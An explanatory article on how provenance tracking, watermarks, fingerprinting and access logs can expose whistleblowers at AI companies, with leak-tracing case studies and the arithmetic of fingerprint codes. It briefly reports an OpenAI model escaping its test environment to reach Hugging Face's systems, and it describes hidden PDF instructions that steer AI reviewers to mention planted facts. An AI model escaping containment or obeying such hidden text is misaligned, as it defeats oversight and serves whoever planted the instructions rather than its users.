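# Protecting whistleblowers at AI companies when documents and AI outputs can be traced

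## What is provenance tracking, and how can it expose someone who reports a safety concern?

Provenance tracking records where a piece of digital content, such as a photograph, a recording, a spreadsheet of test results or a paragraph written by an AI model, came from and what has happened to it since. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey of the field by the American standards agency, describes two main methods, putting a mark into the content and attaching descriptive data to it. Camera makers, publishers and AI companies use both so that readers can check whether a picture is authentic or whether AI wrote a text. Employers use similar methods to find out which employee passed on a document.

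An AI company employee who believes that a model is dangerous, or that the company is handling it carelessly, will usually need evidence to convince anyone else. That evidence may carry marks, or leave records on the company's servers, that lead back to the person who sent it.

### Who reports, and to whom

A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing or danger they learned about through work to a manager, an authority, a journalist or the public. For example, an engineer is a whistleblower if she tells a regulator that her company released a model that had failed a safety test. A source is a person who gives information to a journalist or other outsider, whether or not the law counts that person as a whistleblower. A contractor who describes the same test to a reporter is a source.

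Outsiders depend on people who report safety concerns because much of the important information is available only inside the company. A company may work with a new model for months before the public sees it. During that time, staff test whether the model can help build a weapon or break into a computer network, and they write each other memos about the results. Only staff, contractors and a few invited outside evaluators can read these memos and results. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) observes that most of the available information about developers' practices is what the developers chose, or had, to release. It cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on public disclosure. The average was 34% for training data, 31% for measures against risk and 15% for the models' effects once in use. Those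 scores are two years old, but little has changed in the disclosure of safety incidents. After OpenAI dismissed safety researchers, Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI labs alone, for now, decide what the public learns.

Insiders can be the first to see a risk. In a recent incident, an OpenAI model being tested for its hacking ability broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) find it unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had spotted the risk beforehand and told the government, partly because many of the most serious AI risks break no law yet. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made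 the same complaint in a June 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They added that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns.

Whistleblowers in other industries are also mostly insiders. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, spanning 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. At least 90% of the whistleblowers were employees of the organisation at fault. One exception was Harry Markopolos, who worked out from the outside that Bernard Madoff's investment returns could not be real. Outsiders can investigate an AI model in a similar way, but only after its release.

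Someone at an AI company with a concern might take it to any of these recipients:

- a manager, or the company's internal reporting channel
- the board of directors
- a regulator
- a legislator
- a lawyer
- an outside evaluator, meaning an organisation that tests models independently
- a journalist

Many people report a concern to more than one recipient. In Beri and Baker's cases, half of the first reports went to somebody outside the organisation, and by the last report the share had passed 80%. Each new recipient may mean another copy of the evidence and another set of messages about it that could be traced.

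### The records that lead back to a person

Provenance is the recorded origin and history of a document, image, recording or text. For a test report at an AI company, it might include the names of the evaluator who created the file and the four colleagues who edited it, and the date the final version went to management.

Some of that history sits in metadata, the data stored with a file about its author, device, time or edits. For example, a PDF of a safety assessment may contain the login name of the researcher who exported it. Metadata is fairly easy to lose. NIST notes that social media platforms often strip it from files, and that it generally does not stay with raw text when somebody copies a passage from one program into another.

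A watermark is harder to remove than metadata because it is part of the content itself, in the words or the pixels. It is a signal that software can detect, usually showing where the content came from, such as a faint statistical pattern in the words that a company's chatbot produces. A fingerprint is a watermark that differs for each recipient. If a company sends an incident report to 200 employees and varies the spacing slightly in every copy, a leaked copy shows which employee received it. Engineers also use "digital fingerprint" to mean a hash, a short code that software computes from a file, and NIST's survey uses the phrase this way. Identical copies have the same hash, so it can identify the file but cannot tell one reader from another.

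A company can find a source without any of these, because it also has access logs, which record who opened, printed, copied or sent a file, and when. An access log might show that a particular engineer downloaded the results of a biological weapons test late on a Sunday evening. The logs are stored on the employer's servers, so removing every trace from the document does not change them.

Investigators can use records like these to find a source by elimination. The people who could each be the source, given the evidence, form the anonymity set. *Privacy Terminology* (Hansen and Tschofenig, 2011) defines a person as anonymous as long as nobody can pick that person out from a set of others who might have the same attributes. If 600 employees of an AI company have permission to open a report, the log might show that 40 of them opened it, nine of those in the week before a newspaper quoted it.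 Two of the nine attended a meeting that the article mentions. No single record identifies the source, but together the records reduce the set from 600 people to two, one of whom is innocent and now under suspicion. The set is unlikely to grow again, because investigators will probably remember what they have learned.

### Public provenance and internal tracing

Two systems, often treated as one and called "watermarking" or "provenance," pose very different risks to a source.

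Public provenance is meant to show readers that content is AI-made or that it is authentic. The European Union's AI Act now requires AI companies to mark what their systems generate. Anthropic announced in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that future Claude models will watermark their text so that a detector can estimate how likely it is that Claude was involved. According to the company's help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the commitment applies to models launched in the EU from 2 August 2026. OpenAI has so far focused mostly on images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). Photographs, video and sound can also carry content credentials, which are signed provenance records that software attaches to media files under C2PA, a standard maintained by an industry coalition.

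Employers use internal tracing to find out who held a document, drawing on access logs, document fingerprints and the metadata in office files. Investigators used an employer's records this way in the case of Reality Winner, an American intelligence contractor who sent a printed report to a news site in 2017.

Public watermarks often contain no information about a person. Most proposed text watermarks are what NIST calls "zero-bit", which means a detector can tell only that the mark is present. If an employee asks Claude to tidy up a memo and then leaks it, a detector may find the mark, and Axios reports that proofreading or translation alone can be enough to trigger it. But almost everyone at an AI company might have used Claude this way, so the mark does little to identify the leaker. The access log is a greater danger to the employee than the watermark.

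### How a public mark can feed an internal search

However, the separation between the two systems is not secure, and the identifier is its weakest point. California's AI Transparency Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), requires large AI providers to put a hidden disclosure into the images, video and audio that their systems generate. Where feasible, the disclosure must include the provider's name, the system and its version number, the time and date, and a unique identifier. The act also requires providers to offer the public a detection tool, which must report which system made the file but withhold personal data, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. So a stranger who checks a leaked image with the tool does not learn who made it. But the provider can look up who made it if its own logs connect identifiers, or even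 just times, with user accounts. If the person works at an AI company, that provider may be their employer.

The version number can also help identify a source. If a company applies the same marks to an unreleased model, the mark on a leaked output shows that the source had access to that model, and perhaps only thirty people did. NIST notes that an AI service could also trace text without any mark, by storing everything it generates and comparing a suspect text with that archive. The agency says researchers have hardly studied the privacy consequences.

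Ordinary software can also add a user's name to a file without the user noticing. The human rights group WITNESS published a report in July 2026 with seven scenarios in which content credentials lead to exposure or surveillance. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* retells several of them. In one, a documentary filmmaker installs editing software and enters her name, email address and country. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports, and the setting to turn this off is in an advanced panel she has never opened. Months later, she films a confrontation between managers and workers and anonymously submits the clip, which contains her name, to a press freedom organisation.

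A file can help identify its source even if it contains no names. When software signs a file, it may contact an outside server to get a timestamp or check a certificate, and that server may keep a record linking the file to a device, place and time. In another WITNESS scenario, a human rights organisation carefully conceals its staff in a war zone, but the footage carries the signature of an unusual software tool. The same signature appears throughout the organisation's public archive, and few others in the region use the tool, which leaves too few possible sources to protect the staff's anonymity.

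Photographing a screen avoids a log entry for copying the file, but the photograph has its own provenance and may still be traceable. AGORA's *California AB 853* (2025) summarises an amendment to the California act under which makers of capture devices must embed hidden disclosures by default.

These scenarios are hypothetical, so they show what the technology permits but not how often it happens. According to World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, the C2PA specifications let users remove some sensitive metadata and call for software makers to let creators choose whether to use the system, though a particular product may override both safeguards. WITNESS supports provenance technology and wants it to protect the people who document events as well as authenticate their work. In practice, whether a file is safe for a source to share depends on settings and server logs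 that the source mostly cannot inspect.

### Three kinds of safety

A source can be protected in three ways. Anonymity means that nobody learns the source's name. Confidentiality means that the recipient knows the name but must keep it secret. Protection from retaliation means that the employer may well know the name, but the law or the company's own rules forbid it to dismiss, demote, sue or otherwise harm the person for reporting.

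Companies and officials often offer several protections for whistleblowers together. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Microsoft's promise that employees can report concerns about AI "with protection from retaliation and the option for anonymity". Bommasani and colleagues give an example of confidentiality from aviation, where NASA collects confidential reports of safety incidents on behalf of the aviation regulator.

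Anonymity, confidentiality and protection from retaliation depend on different things. Anonymity depends on whether the records single somebody out, and a promise doesn't change what is in an access log. Confidentiality depends on the recipient, who may be careless or may come under legal pressure to give up the name. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, describes a news agency that wants to vouch that one of its photographers took a picture without being able to tell which one, so that nobody can compel it to say. Protection from retaliation depends on law and proof. An employer can usually give another reason for a dismissal, and almost no one can prove that it was retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues make this point about a January 2026 dismissal at OpenAI, which the company attributes to other causes.

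Beri and Baker's cases suggest that anonymity is important protection. Only 13% of their whistleblowers reported anonymously, and between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, a range that reflects cases with missing information. Beri and Baker warn that anonymous reporting is probably more common among whistleblowers in general, because a person whose name never came out is less likely to become famous.

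When anonymity fails, a source depends more on the recipient's confidentiality and on rules against retaliation. If an AI company's logs narrow the suspects to three people, and the journalist or regulator who knows the source's name refuses to confirm it, the company has only a suspicion and the source may keep the job. If the logs narrow the suspects to one, the recipient's silence no longer hides the source from the employer, and only rules against retaliation can protect the source from dismissal. Those rules have to be in force before the disclosure, because the employer will still know who the source is, whatever a court later orders.

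## How have documents given away the people who passed them on?

Most of what the public knows about how investigators find a source comes from American prosecutions over government secrets. Before the FBI arrests someone or searches a house, an agent usually has to explain in a sworn affidavit why the evidence points to that person, and courts often release the affidavit later. Companies seldom publish anything comparable. An affidavit gives only the government's side and may leave out methods an agency wants to keep secret, but it is better evidence than outsiders' guesses after an arrest.

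### Reality Winner

In February 2017 Reality Winner, a 25-year-old former US Air Force linguist with a Top Secret clearance, took a contractor's job at a National Security Agency (NSA) facility in Georgia. On 9 May she searched the agency's classified system and found a four-day-old report on attempts by Russian military intelligence to hack American voting systems. She printed it, carried it out of the building and mailed it anonymously to The Intercept, an online news outlet.

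In *Application for a Search Warrant*, the FBI agent Justin Garrick (2017) described how The Intercept twice tried to check that the report was genuine. On 24 May a reporter texted photographs of the pages to an acquaintance who worked for a government contractor, and mentioned that the envelope had an Augusta, Georgia postmark. The acquaintance thought the pages were fake. On 30 May The Intercept contacted the NSA about its upcoming story and gave the agency a copy of the report. The NSA told the FBI on 1 June, and the acquaintance reported the text messages to the NSA at about the same time.

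*Criminal Complaint* (Garrick, 2017) describes how the NSA traced that copy to Winner. The pages looked folded or creased, which suggested that somebody had printed them and carried them out by hand. The agency found from its records that six people had printed the report. It audited their desk computers and found email contact with The Intercept only on Winner's. On 3 June, she admitted to FBI agents at her home that she had printed the report, removed it and mailed it.

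The creases mattered because they suggested to the agency that the report had been printed. Without them, it would have had to consider everyone who had opened the report, a number Garrick does not give. Emails then singled out Winner from the six people who had printed it, although the emails had nothing to do with the leak. On 30 March, five weeks before the report existed, Winner had apparently written from her personal Gmail account to ask for transcripts of a podcast, and The Intercept had replied to confirm a subscription. If another of the six had also written in about the podcast, the audit would have left two suspects. Garrick also noted that the report was unrelated to Winner's job and was the only intelligence report she printed that month, and her confession removed any remaining doubt.

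Prosecutors charged Winner under the Espionage Act with one count of unlawfully retaining and transmitting national defence information, which carries up to ten years in prison. She pleaded guilty. In August 2018 the judge accepted the sentence both sides had agreed on, 63 months in prison and three years of supervised release, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Government Contractor Sentenced for Removing and Transmitting Classified Materials*. She left prison in 2021. Michigan Public (2025) reports that a lasting non-disclosure agreement stops her from discussing the document's contents.

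### The yellow dots

On 5 June, two days after Winner's arrest, The Intercept published its story with scans of the report. Readers who zoomed in on the white parts of the pages found faint yellow dots, and many people have since attributed her arrest to them.

Most colour laser printers add some mark of this kind. According to EFF, a digital rights group that has studied the technology for years, governments and printer makers secretly agreed on it. It was originally meant to help investigate counterfeit money, but the technology isn't limited to that use. A later generation of printers apparently adds no extra dots but slightly rearranges the ones it would print anyway, so a page with no visible pattern may still carry a code.

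The printer in Winner's case was a Xerox DocuColor. It prints its dots in a grid 15 columns wide and 8 rows high, repeated across the page. Each column stands for a number. Seven of the rows are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the number is the sum of the rows that contain a dot, so dots in the 16 and 4 rows make 20. The eighth row is for catching errors. The printer adds a dot there when one is needed to make the column's total odd, so a column with an even total must have lost a dot or gained a stray speck. Five of the columns give the minute, hour, day, month and year of printing. Four more give the printer's serial number, two digits at a time.

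Robert Graham, who runs a security company, showed on its blog, Errata Security (2017), how to read the dot pattern. He enlarged a blank area of the scan, took a screenshot and entered the positions of the dots in EFF's online decoding tool. Nieman Lab quotes his finding that a printer with model number 54 and serial number 29535218 printed the page at 6:20 on 9 May 2017. Others who tried it got the same result, and the date matches the one in Garrick's affidavits. The dots don't include a name. To link the printer to a person, Graham assumed, reasonably, that the NSA kept a record of who was using it at that minute.

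The NSA kept print records and had already used them to narrow the list to six people. Fortune (2017) noted that the printer's tracking dots came to light through outside experts, not the FBI's account, and Garrick's arrest affidavit never mentions them. The published scans cannot have led the FBI to Winner, because she was in custody before they appeared. The NSA could have read the dots on the copy that The Intercept gave it on 30 May, and Garrick told the court that his affidavit did not include everything he knew. But the agency would still have needed its print records to turn the dots into a name.

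Techdirt's *How Document-Tracking Dots Helped The FBI Track Down Russian Hacking Doc Leaker* (2017) claims that the dots made it much easier to link Winner to the document, but this is an inference that the court papers don't support. EFF thought the dots quite possibly played no role in the investigation.

### The Intercept's mistakes

In July 2017, The Intercept's editor-in-chief, Betsy Reed, took responsibility and conceded that the outlet should have done more to protect a source who was anonymous even to its own staff (*First Look to Support Defense of Reality Winner in Espionage Act Prosecution*, 2017). She gave no details because the criminal case was still open.

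The details came out three years later, when the New York Times columnist Ben Smith obtained more than 100 pages of internal records. His column, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *The Intercept promised to reveal everything. Then its own scandal hit*, says the lead reporter put the document in his bag and took a train to New York. He never consulted the outlet's security specialists, who sat near his desk. He told the internal inquiry that he had thought the government might audit its printers, but then forgot about it. A second review, by a lawyer at the parent company, identified three central problems: giving the document to the NSA, discussing the postmark and publishing the pages with their markings.

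The Intercept (2020) answered that it had admitted its errors in 2017 but that they were not the reason Winner was caught. It quoted the Washington Post's judgement that her own mistakes would probably have exposed her anyway. Smith wrote that Reed gave the first inquiry into the outlet's conduct to a subordinate, while The Intercept says an outside lawyer conducted it. Laura Poitras, who co-founded The Intercept, calls the affair a cover-up in *Open Letter from Laura Poitras*. She says the outlet's parent company fired her for raising concerns about source protection.

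The affidavits support part of The Intercept's defence about how Winner was caught. Any accurate story would have shown the NSA which report had leaked, and the agency's logs already contained the six names. When the judge sentenced Winner, The Intercept (2018) similarly wrote that the government had used "multiple methods" to find her. But The Intercept did make the search easier. The copy showed the NSA that the report had been leaked on paper, which a question about its contents would not have done. The agency also received the copy almost a week before publication, and Winner had confessed by the time the story came out.

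### Two accounts of a leak at Tesla

Tesla's hunt for a leaker in 2008 is probably the best-known corporate example of tracing a leak with a hidden mark, though Tesla may not have used one. That autumn, the gossip site Valleywag published an employee's letter about how little cash Tesla had left, and Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, wanted to know who was responsible.

Musk's version, posted on Twitter in 2022, is that Tesla identified a leaker by sending everyone what looked like the same email. He said the sentences were separated by either one or two spaces, in a pattern that formed a binary code unique to each copy.

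Ashlee Vance had told a different story in his 2015 biography of Musk. In Vance's account, Musk copied the text of the published letter into a Word document, noted its size, sent it to a printer and searched the printer logs for an earlier job of the same size. He found the employee who had printed the original, who apologised in writing and resigned.

The accounts are hard to reconcile as descriptions of the same search, because a code in Tesla's outgoing emails could identify someone who forwarded an email but not someone who wrote their own letter. They may describe two separate searches, since a company that is losing secrets has reason to try more than one method. Musk was there, but he was writing 14 years later. Vance wrote sooner and gives more specific steps. No court tested either version, so the case shows that a spacing code is a plausible method but is weak evidence that one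 ever caught anybody.

### Screenshots, photographs and planted stories

A more recent case involves a badly cropped screenshot. In January 2026 the FBI arrested Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a systems administrator for a government contractor in Maryland, on suspicion of passing classified reports to the Washington Post. Johnson (2026) alleges in *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for Warrants* that on 28 October 2025 Perez-Lugones took a screenshot of a Top Secret report, pasted it into an unmarked Word document and printed it. The report ended with four bullet points, and the crop made one of them illegible. Three days later the Post published an article that quoted the other three.

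The crop was an unintended mark that made his copy of the report different from everyone else's. It would have been a weak clue on its own, since a journalist may have many reasons to leave out a bullet point, but the employer had kept a copy of the printout to compare with the article. Reader Supported News' *FBI's Washington Post Investigation Shows How Your Printer Can Snitch on You* points out that the employer could see the contents of printed pages as well as the file names and times. Perez-Lugones had allegedly left the file named "Document1", which would have hidden its contents only from an auditor who looked at the names alone.

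The timing also counted against him. The five articles Johnson lists appeared between one and six days after Perez-Lugones allegedly printed or opened the matching reports. The FBI watched him daily from 12 December and never saw him meet the journalist, Hannah Natanson, so Johnson concluded that he was sending the material electronically. When agents stopped him on 8 January, he unlocked his phone and agreed to a search. He and Natanson had been using Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and had set their messages to disappear after a day, but the latest ones were still on the phone. A grand jury then indicted him on five counts of transmitting classified information and one of retaining it, according to the Justice Department's *Maryland Man Indicted on Unlawful Transmission and Retention of Classified National Defense*.

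The case against Ian Brinksman, a systems developer for a CIA contractor, also involves access records. The FBI arrested him on 23 October 2026. The Justice Department's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026) accuses him of giving secrets to someone who repeatedly published them online. Gosztola (2026), in *DOJ Accuses CIA Contractor Of Leaking To Anti-Imperialist Substack*, reports that, according to the FBI, he opened at least five reports in a classified database and shared details with the journalist Aida Chavez, whose articles appeared between March and October. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026) adds that the reports allegedly fell outside his work duties. The same was true of Winner. An employee who opens a file unrelated to their job stands out in an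 access log, even if hundreds of colleagues opened it too.

A photograph of a document may also show the room around it. In 2023, pictures of classified American papers spread from Discord, a chat service. New York Times reporters matched details at the edges of some pictures with family photographs of the childhood home of Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. The FBI had identified him separately. Another Discord user described him to agents, Discord handed over the name and address on his account, and a government log showed that he had opened one of the documents about a day before that user reposted it. Teixeira had shared the papers with online friends and was not reporting any wrongdoing. He pleaded guilty, and in November 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

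Metadata can reveal a location that the picture doesn't show. Graham's post on Errata Security recalls how Vice published a photograph of John McAfee, the antivirus pioneer, with the GPS coordinates still in the file. In 2012, police in Belize wanted to question McAfee about a killing, and the coordinates showed that he had crossed into Guatemala, where the authorities detained him within days. McAfee was a known fugitive, not an anonymous source, but the same data in a picture that such a source took at home would give away the address.

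In a canary trap, the person looking for a leak gives each suspect a slightly different version of a document and waits to see which version gets out. Coleen Rooney, who is married to the footballer Wayne Rooney, used one in 2019 after stories from her private Instagram account kept reaching The Sun newspaper. She made up several stories and changed her settings so that only Rebekah Vardy's account could see them. The Sun printed them, and Rooney publicly named the account. Vardy sued for libel and lost in July 2022, when the High Court in London found the accusation substantially true. The trap could not prove who was using the account, so the judge relied on other evidence, including messages between Vardy and her agent, and concluded that the agent had probably passed on information with Vardy's knowledge.

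### How often a hidden mark decided the case

| Case | Trace left | Evidence that decided the identification | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2008 | Text of a leaked letter or email | Disputed: a spacing code (Musk) or a printer log (Vance) | Employee resigned |
| John McAfee, 2012 | GPS coordinates in a photograph | The coordinates, which gave his location | Detained in Guatemala |
| Reality Winner, 2017 | Creases, print log, emails, yellow dots | Print log and emails, then her confession | 63 months in prison |
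| Rebekah Vardy, 2019 | Invented stories visible to one account | The trap for the account, messages and other evidence for the person | Lost her libel case |
| Jack Teixeira, 2023 | Background of photographs, account details, access log | A witness, Discord's account records and the access log | 15 years in prison |
| Aurelio Perez-Lugones, 2026 (alleged) | Cropped screenshot, stored printouts, Signal messages | Print and access records, then messages on his phone | Indicted on six counts |
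| Ian Brinksman, 2026 (alleged) | Access to reports in a database | Not fully public, but the charge cites at least five reports he opened | Arrested and charged |

A deliberately hidden mark identified the source in only one of these cases, Tesla's, and only if Musk's account is right. Winner's pages had such a mark, but the FBI built its case without mentioning it. In the prosecutions, the evidence came mainly from routine records such as print logs, database logs, email and account details. Nearly every large company keeps the same kinds of records, and retyping a document does not erase them.

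These seven cases were chosen for their variety, so they cannot show how common each method is, and public cases may understate the use of hidden marks. An investigator who used a secret method to identify someone may prefer to use only evidence that is safe to reveal in court, such as a print log, if that is enough to convince a judge. A private employer has even less reason to reveal its methods. It can dismiss an employee for a breach of policy without saying how it learned of the breach, and an employee who signs a settlement may be unable to talk about it. The prosecutions also come from workplaces that handle state secrets, where logging is unusually thorough.

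The record also omits most sources who were never found, which makes tracing look more reliable than it is. One of the few failed searches on record began in 1971, after activists broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailed copies of its files to newspapers. Xerox helped the FBI work out that the copies came from a Xerox 660 and supplied a list of customers who leased that model, but then refused to help further. The FBI put more than 200 agents on the case but never prosecuted anyone for the burglary. Several of the burglars identified themselves in 2014.

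## How can a hidden mark single out one reader among thousands?

Those prosecutions relied mostly on ordinary logs, but an access log shows only who opened a document. If 40 people opened it, all 40 are suspects. A fingerprint, a watermark that differs for each recipient, can show whose copy leaked.

Fingerprinting takes four steps:

1. Someone finds places in the document where either of two versions would do, such as "began" or "started" in the second sentence.
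2. Software gives each recipient a different combination of versions.
3. The employer records who received which combination.
4. When a copy turns up in public, an investigator reads its combination and looks it up.

*Attestream* (2026), a design for sending data to many customers, applies these steps to text, tables and images. It adds a delivery record with two signatures as evidence of exactly which copy each customer received.

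### The arithmetic for a company of 3,000

Each two-way choice of wording doubles the number of possible versions of a memo. Eleven choices give 2,048 versions and twelve give 4,096, so a hypothetical company with 3,000 employees could send each of them a different version by varying twelve words.

A newspaper may print only part of the memo, and an investigator can read only the marks in that part.

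| Marks in the excerpt | Possible combinations | Employees who share each one, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 188 |
| 6 | 64 | 47 |
| 8 | 256 | 12 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 1 |

An excerpt with eight of the twelve marks leaves about 12 suspects. The company can also check its access log, and if only 40 of the 3,000 opened the memo, that rules out most of the 12. The chance that at least one of the other 39 readers has the same eight marks as the source is about 14%, so the excerpt and the log together identify one person about six times out of seven.

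A company can also create each copy only when somebody opens the file. If forty people open it, six two-way choices are enough to tell their copies apart, because they give 64 combinations. A document of a few sentences has room for six.

### Where the marks go

The oldest way to hide a mark in text is to change how the text looks on the page. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025) traces marks in characters and spacing back to 1995. A line can sit slightly higher than usual, or a gap between words can be slightly wider. The spacing code Musk described at Tesla was a crude example.

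Digital text can also contain invisible characters that have no width. Software can insert a pattern of them between ordinary letters, and copying a paragraph into an email usually copies the pattern too.

A mark made through word choice is harder to spot because the text contains nothing hidden. *Attestream* marks text with synonyms, equivalent phrasings, punctuation and formatting. According to Fernandez and colleagues, older methods that edit text this way typically fit one or two marks into a sentence, so twelve marks need six to twelve sentences.

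Tables can carry marks in their numbers. *NCorr-FP* (2025) describes a method for giving each recipient of a dataset a slightly different copy that is still useful for analysis. In a spreadsheet of an AI model's test scores, the last decimal place could vary from one reader to the next. *Attestream* traces a leaked table by comparing its rows with the version each recipient should have and looking for the closest match.

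Software can spread a faint pattern of changes over a whole image, using a different pattern for each recipient. To trace a leaked image, it checks which pattern matches best. Compression or filtering damages the pattern but seldom destroys all of it. An employer can also overlay a screen with a pattern that is too faint to notice and depends on who has logged in. A phone photograph of the screen may capture that pattern. Software can mark audio in the same way, with small changes that listeners don't hear.

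### Canary traps

A canary trap is the simplest form of fingerprinting, and it often varies the facts in a document, as well as the wording, from copy to copy. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014) describes a version called the barium meal, in which investigators work from newspaper accounts of the leaked information, so they don't need the leaked document itself. If only one employee's copy put a meeting on the 14th and the article gives that date, the date is enough to identify that employee's copy as the source.

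The term "canary trap" comes from Tom Clancy's 1987 novel *Patriot Games*. Its hero writes six versions of each summary paragraph in a secret report and makes the prose lurid so that reporters will want to quote it word for word. Real traps can use more ordinary details. Apple reportedly caught a leaker in 2023 by emailing different people different combinations of software release dates.

False facts planted to identify a leaker also reach honest readers. An AI company that varied the result of a safety test from copy to copy would mislead the people who have to act on it. Varying a trivial detail, such as a meeting date or a project's code name, is more sensible.

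Invented entries in a list do less harm. Mapmakers have long added fake "trap streets" to expose rivals who copy their maps. Similarly, a list of names can include a few fake people, different in each copy.

### Which marks survive copying

How long a mark lasts depends mostly on where it is.

| Where the mark is | Screenshot or photograph | Retyping word for word | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
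| Spacing and layout | Often survives | Lost | Lost |
| Invisible characters | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Word choice | Survives | Survives | Mostly lost |
| Faint pattern in an image or on a screen | Often survives | Lost | Lost |
| Choice of facts, names or numbers | Survives | Survives | Often survives |

A source can't be sure that a particular document is unmarked. Employees see only their own copy, in which every word looks ordinary, and they don't know what kinds of marks the employer might have used. The employer may have used several at once, so a retyped memo can lose the marks in its spacing but keep those in its wording. A search for invisible characters won't find other kinds of marks. Comparing the document with a colleague's copy reveals only the differences between the two, and both may contain other marks that they share. Paraphrasing everything still leaves the facts, one of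 which may have been planted to identify the reader.

### Language models as markers

Until recently, anyone marking a memo through its wording had to find the interchangeable words or rely on a crude program. A language model can now rewrite the whole memo instead. Fernandez and colleagues at Meta tested how well this works with several existing watermarking methods.

In one of these methods, a model paraphrases the text passage by passage. Before it picks each word (strictly a token, which may be only part of a word), a secret key and the words just before it determine which half of the vocabulary is green and which half is red. The model then favours green words, and a detector with the same key counts them. Unmarked text should be about half green, and fewer than one unmarked text in 500 would have 65 or more green words out of 100 by chance.

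A test like this detects the mark of one key, so to trace a leak the employer would need a separate key for each recipient. Testing more keys makes a false match more likely. If an investigator tries the keys of all 3,000 employees on the same 100 words, about five innocent people would reach 65 by chance. To keep the chance of any false match at 1%, the investigator would have to raise the threshold to 73.

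Longer texts largely solve this problem. With excerpts of about 500 tokens from Dickens novels, Fernandez and colleagues got marks so strong that chance would produce them about once in 10<sup>19</sup> tries, so checking a text against 3,000 keys would still be very unlikely to produce a false match. That result is for text that nobody edited after it was marked.

Rewriting can also damage a document. In one example, a passage from *A Christmas Carol*, Scrooge lists the bits of food that might have made him imagine a ghost, and the marked version drops the crumb of cheese. Dropping an item from a list of failed safety tests would be a serious error.

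Computer code was much harder to mark, because a program has to keep working. In one of the more successful settings, 71% of the rewritten programs still passed their tests, and the detector found the mark in only 29% of those. The programs were short, averaging 80 tokens in one set and 180 in the other, so a mark might be easier to detect in a large file.

Other methods hide a longer message, which can identify a recipient directly. *SAEMark* (2025) describes an earlier paraphrasing system that puts one two-way mark in each sentence, so twelve sentences would be enough for the invented company. *HiMark* (2026), a method for text originally generated by an AI model, reports 90% accuracy in reading 32 marks from 300 tokens after a paraphrase. But *XMark* (2026) points out that all existing methods of this type need enough text, and a newspaper may quote only a sentence or two.

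The recent experiment most relevant to a source hides the mark in the choice of which facts a text mentions. In *SemTrace*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to detect from an AI model's output alone whether someone had given it a particular document. They took research papers from two machine learning conferences, chose 24 true facts from each paper, mostly ones that a review would be unlikely to mention, and arranged them in 12 pairs. Then they added invisible text to each PDF telling any AI model that read it to mention a particular fact from each pair.

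A model wrote reviews of the papers, and a second model checked which facts the reviews contained. Reviews of marked papers gave a clear answer for nearly 11 of the 12 pairs, compared with fewer than two for unmarked papers. The researchers could identify at least 98% of the reviews of marked papers with no false alarms. After having the reviews paraphrased, they could still identify 68% for one conference and 92% for the other using the same threshold.

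An employee at an AI company might ask an outside chatbot to summarize a memo to avoid passing on the original wording. If the memo contained a mark like this, details in the summary could still identify that employee's copy.

The evidence for this is limited so far. Zhang and colleagues call their results preliminary. They tested whether a review came from one known copy, and did not try to pick the right copy out of many. Each of their codes uses the first fact from six pairs and the second fact from the other six, which allows only 924 combinations, too few to give each of 3,000 employees a different code. They also used a single model to write the reviews, in a fixed format with a set place for each fact. A model that ignores hidden instructions would not produce the mark.

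### When recipients compare copies

Two people with different copies can compare them to see where they differ, then alter the marks they find to hide who they are. Cryptographers call this collusion, and Boneh and Shaw studied it in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*.

A simple code works badly when readers mix their copies. Two copies with twelve marks each will differ in about six places, so two employees at the invented company could combine their versions in 64 ways, 62 of which match neither original. The company has given out 3,000 of its 4,096 combinations, so nearly three quarters of those 62 belong to somebody else. Blayer and Tassa warn in *Improved Versions of Tardos’ Fingerprinting Scheme* that a mixed copy may be identical to one that an innocent person received. An investigator who looked up the combination would then confidently accuse that person.

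The two employees can't see the six marks that are the same in both copies, and those marks would still narrow the search to about 47 people. Codes that resist collusion rely on marks like these.

Boneh and Shaw's basic code puts the recipients in order and divides the marks into blocks. For example, recipient 17 has one version throughout block 16 and the other version throughout block 17, while everyone else has the same version in both. A secret shuffle then scatters the marks through the document. A group of colluders without recipient 17 cannot tell the two blocks apart, so they will treat both in roughly the same way. If one version is clearly more common in one block of the leaked copy than in the other, recipient 17 must have taken part. The drawback is that the code's length grows with at least the cube of the number of recipients. The length of Boneh and Shaw's improved code grows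 with the fourth power of the number of colluders, but only slowly with the number of recipients.

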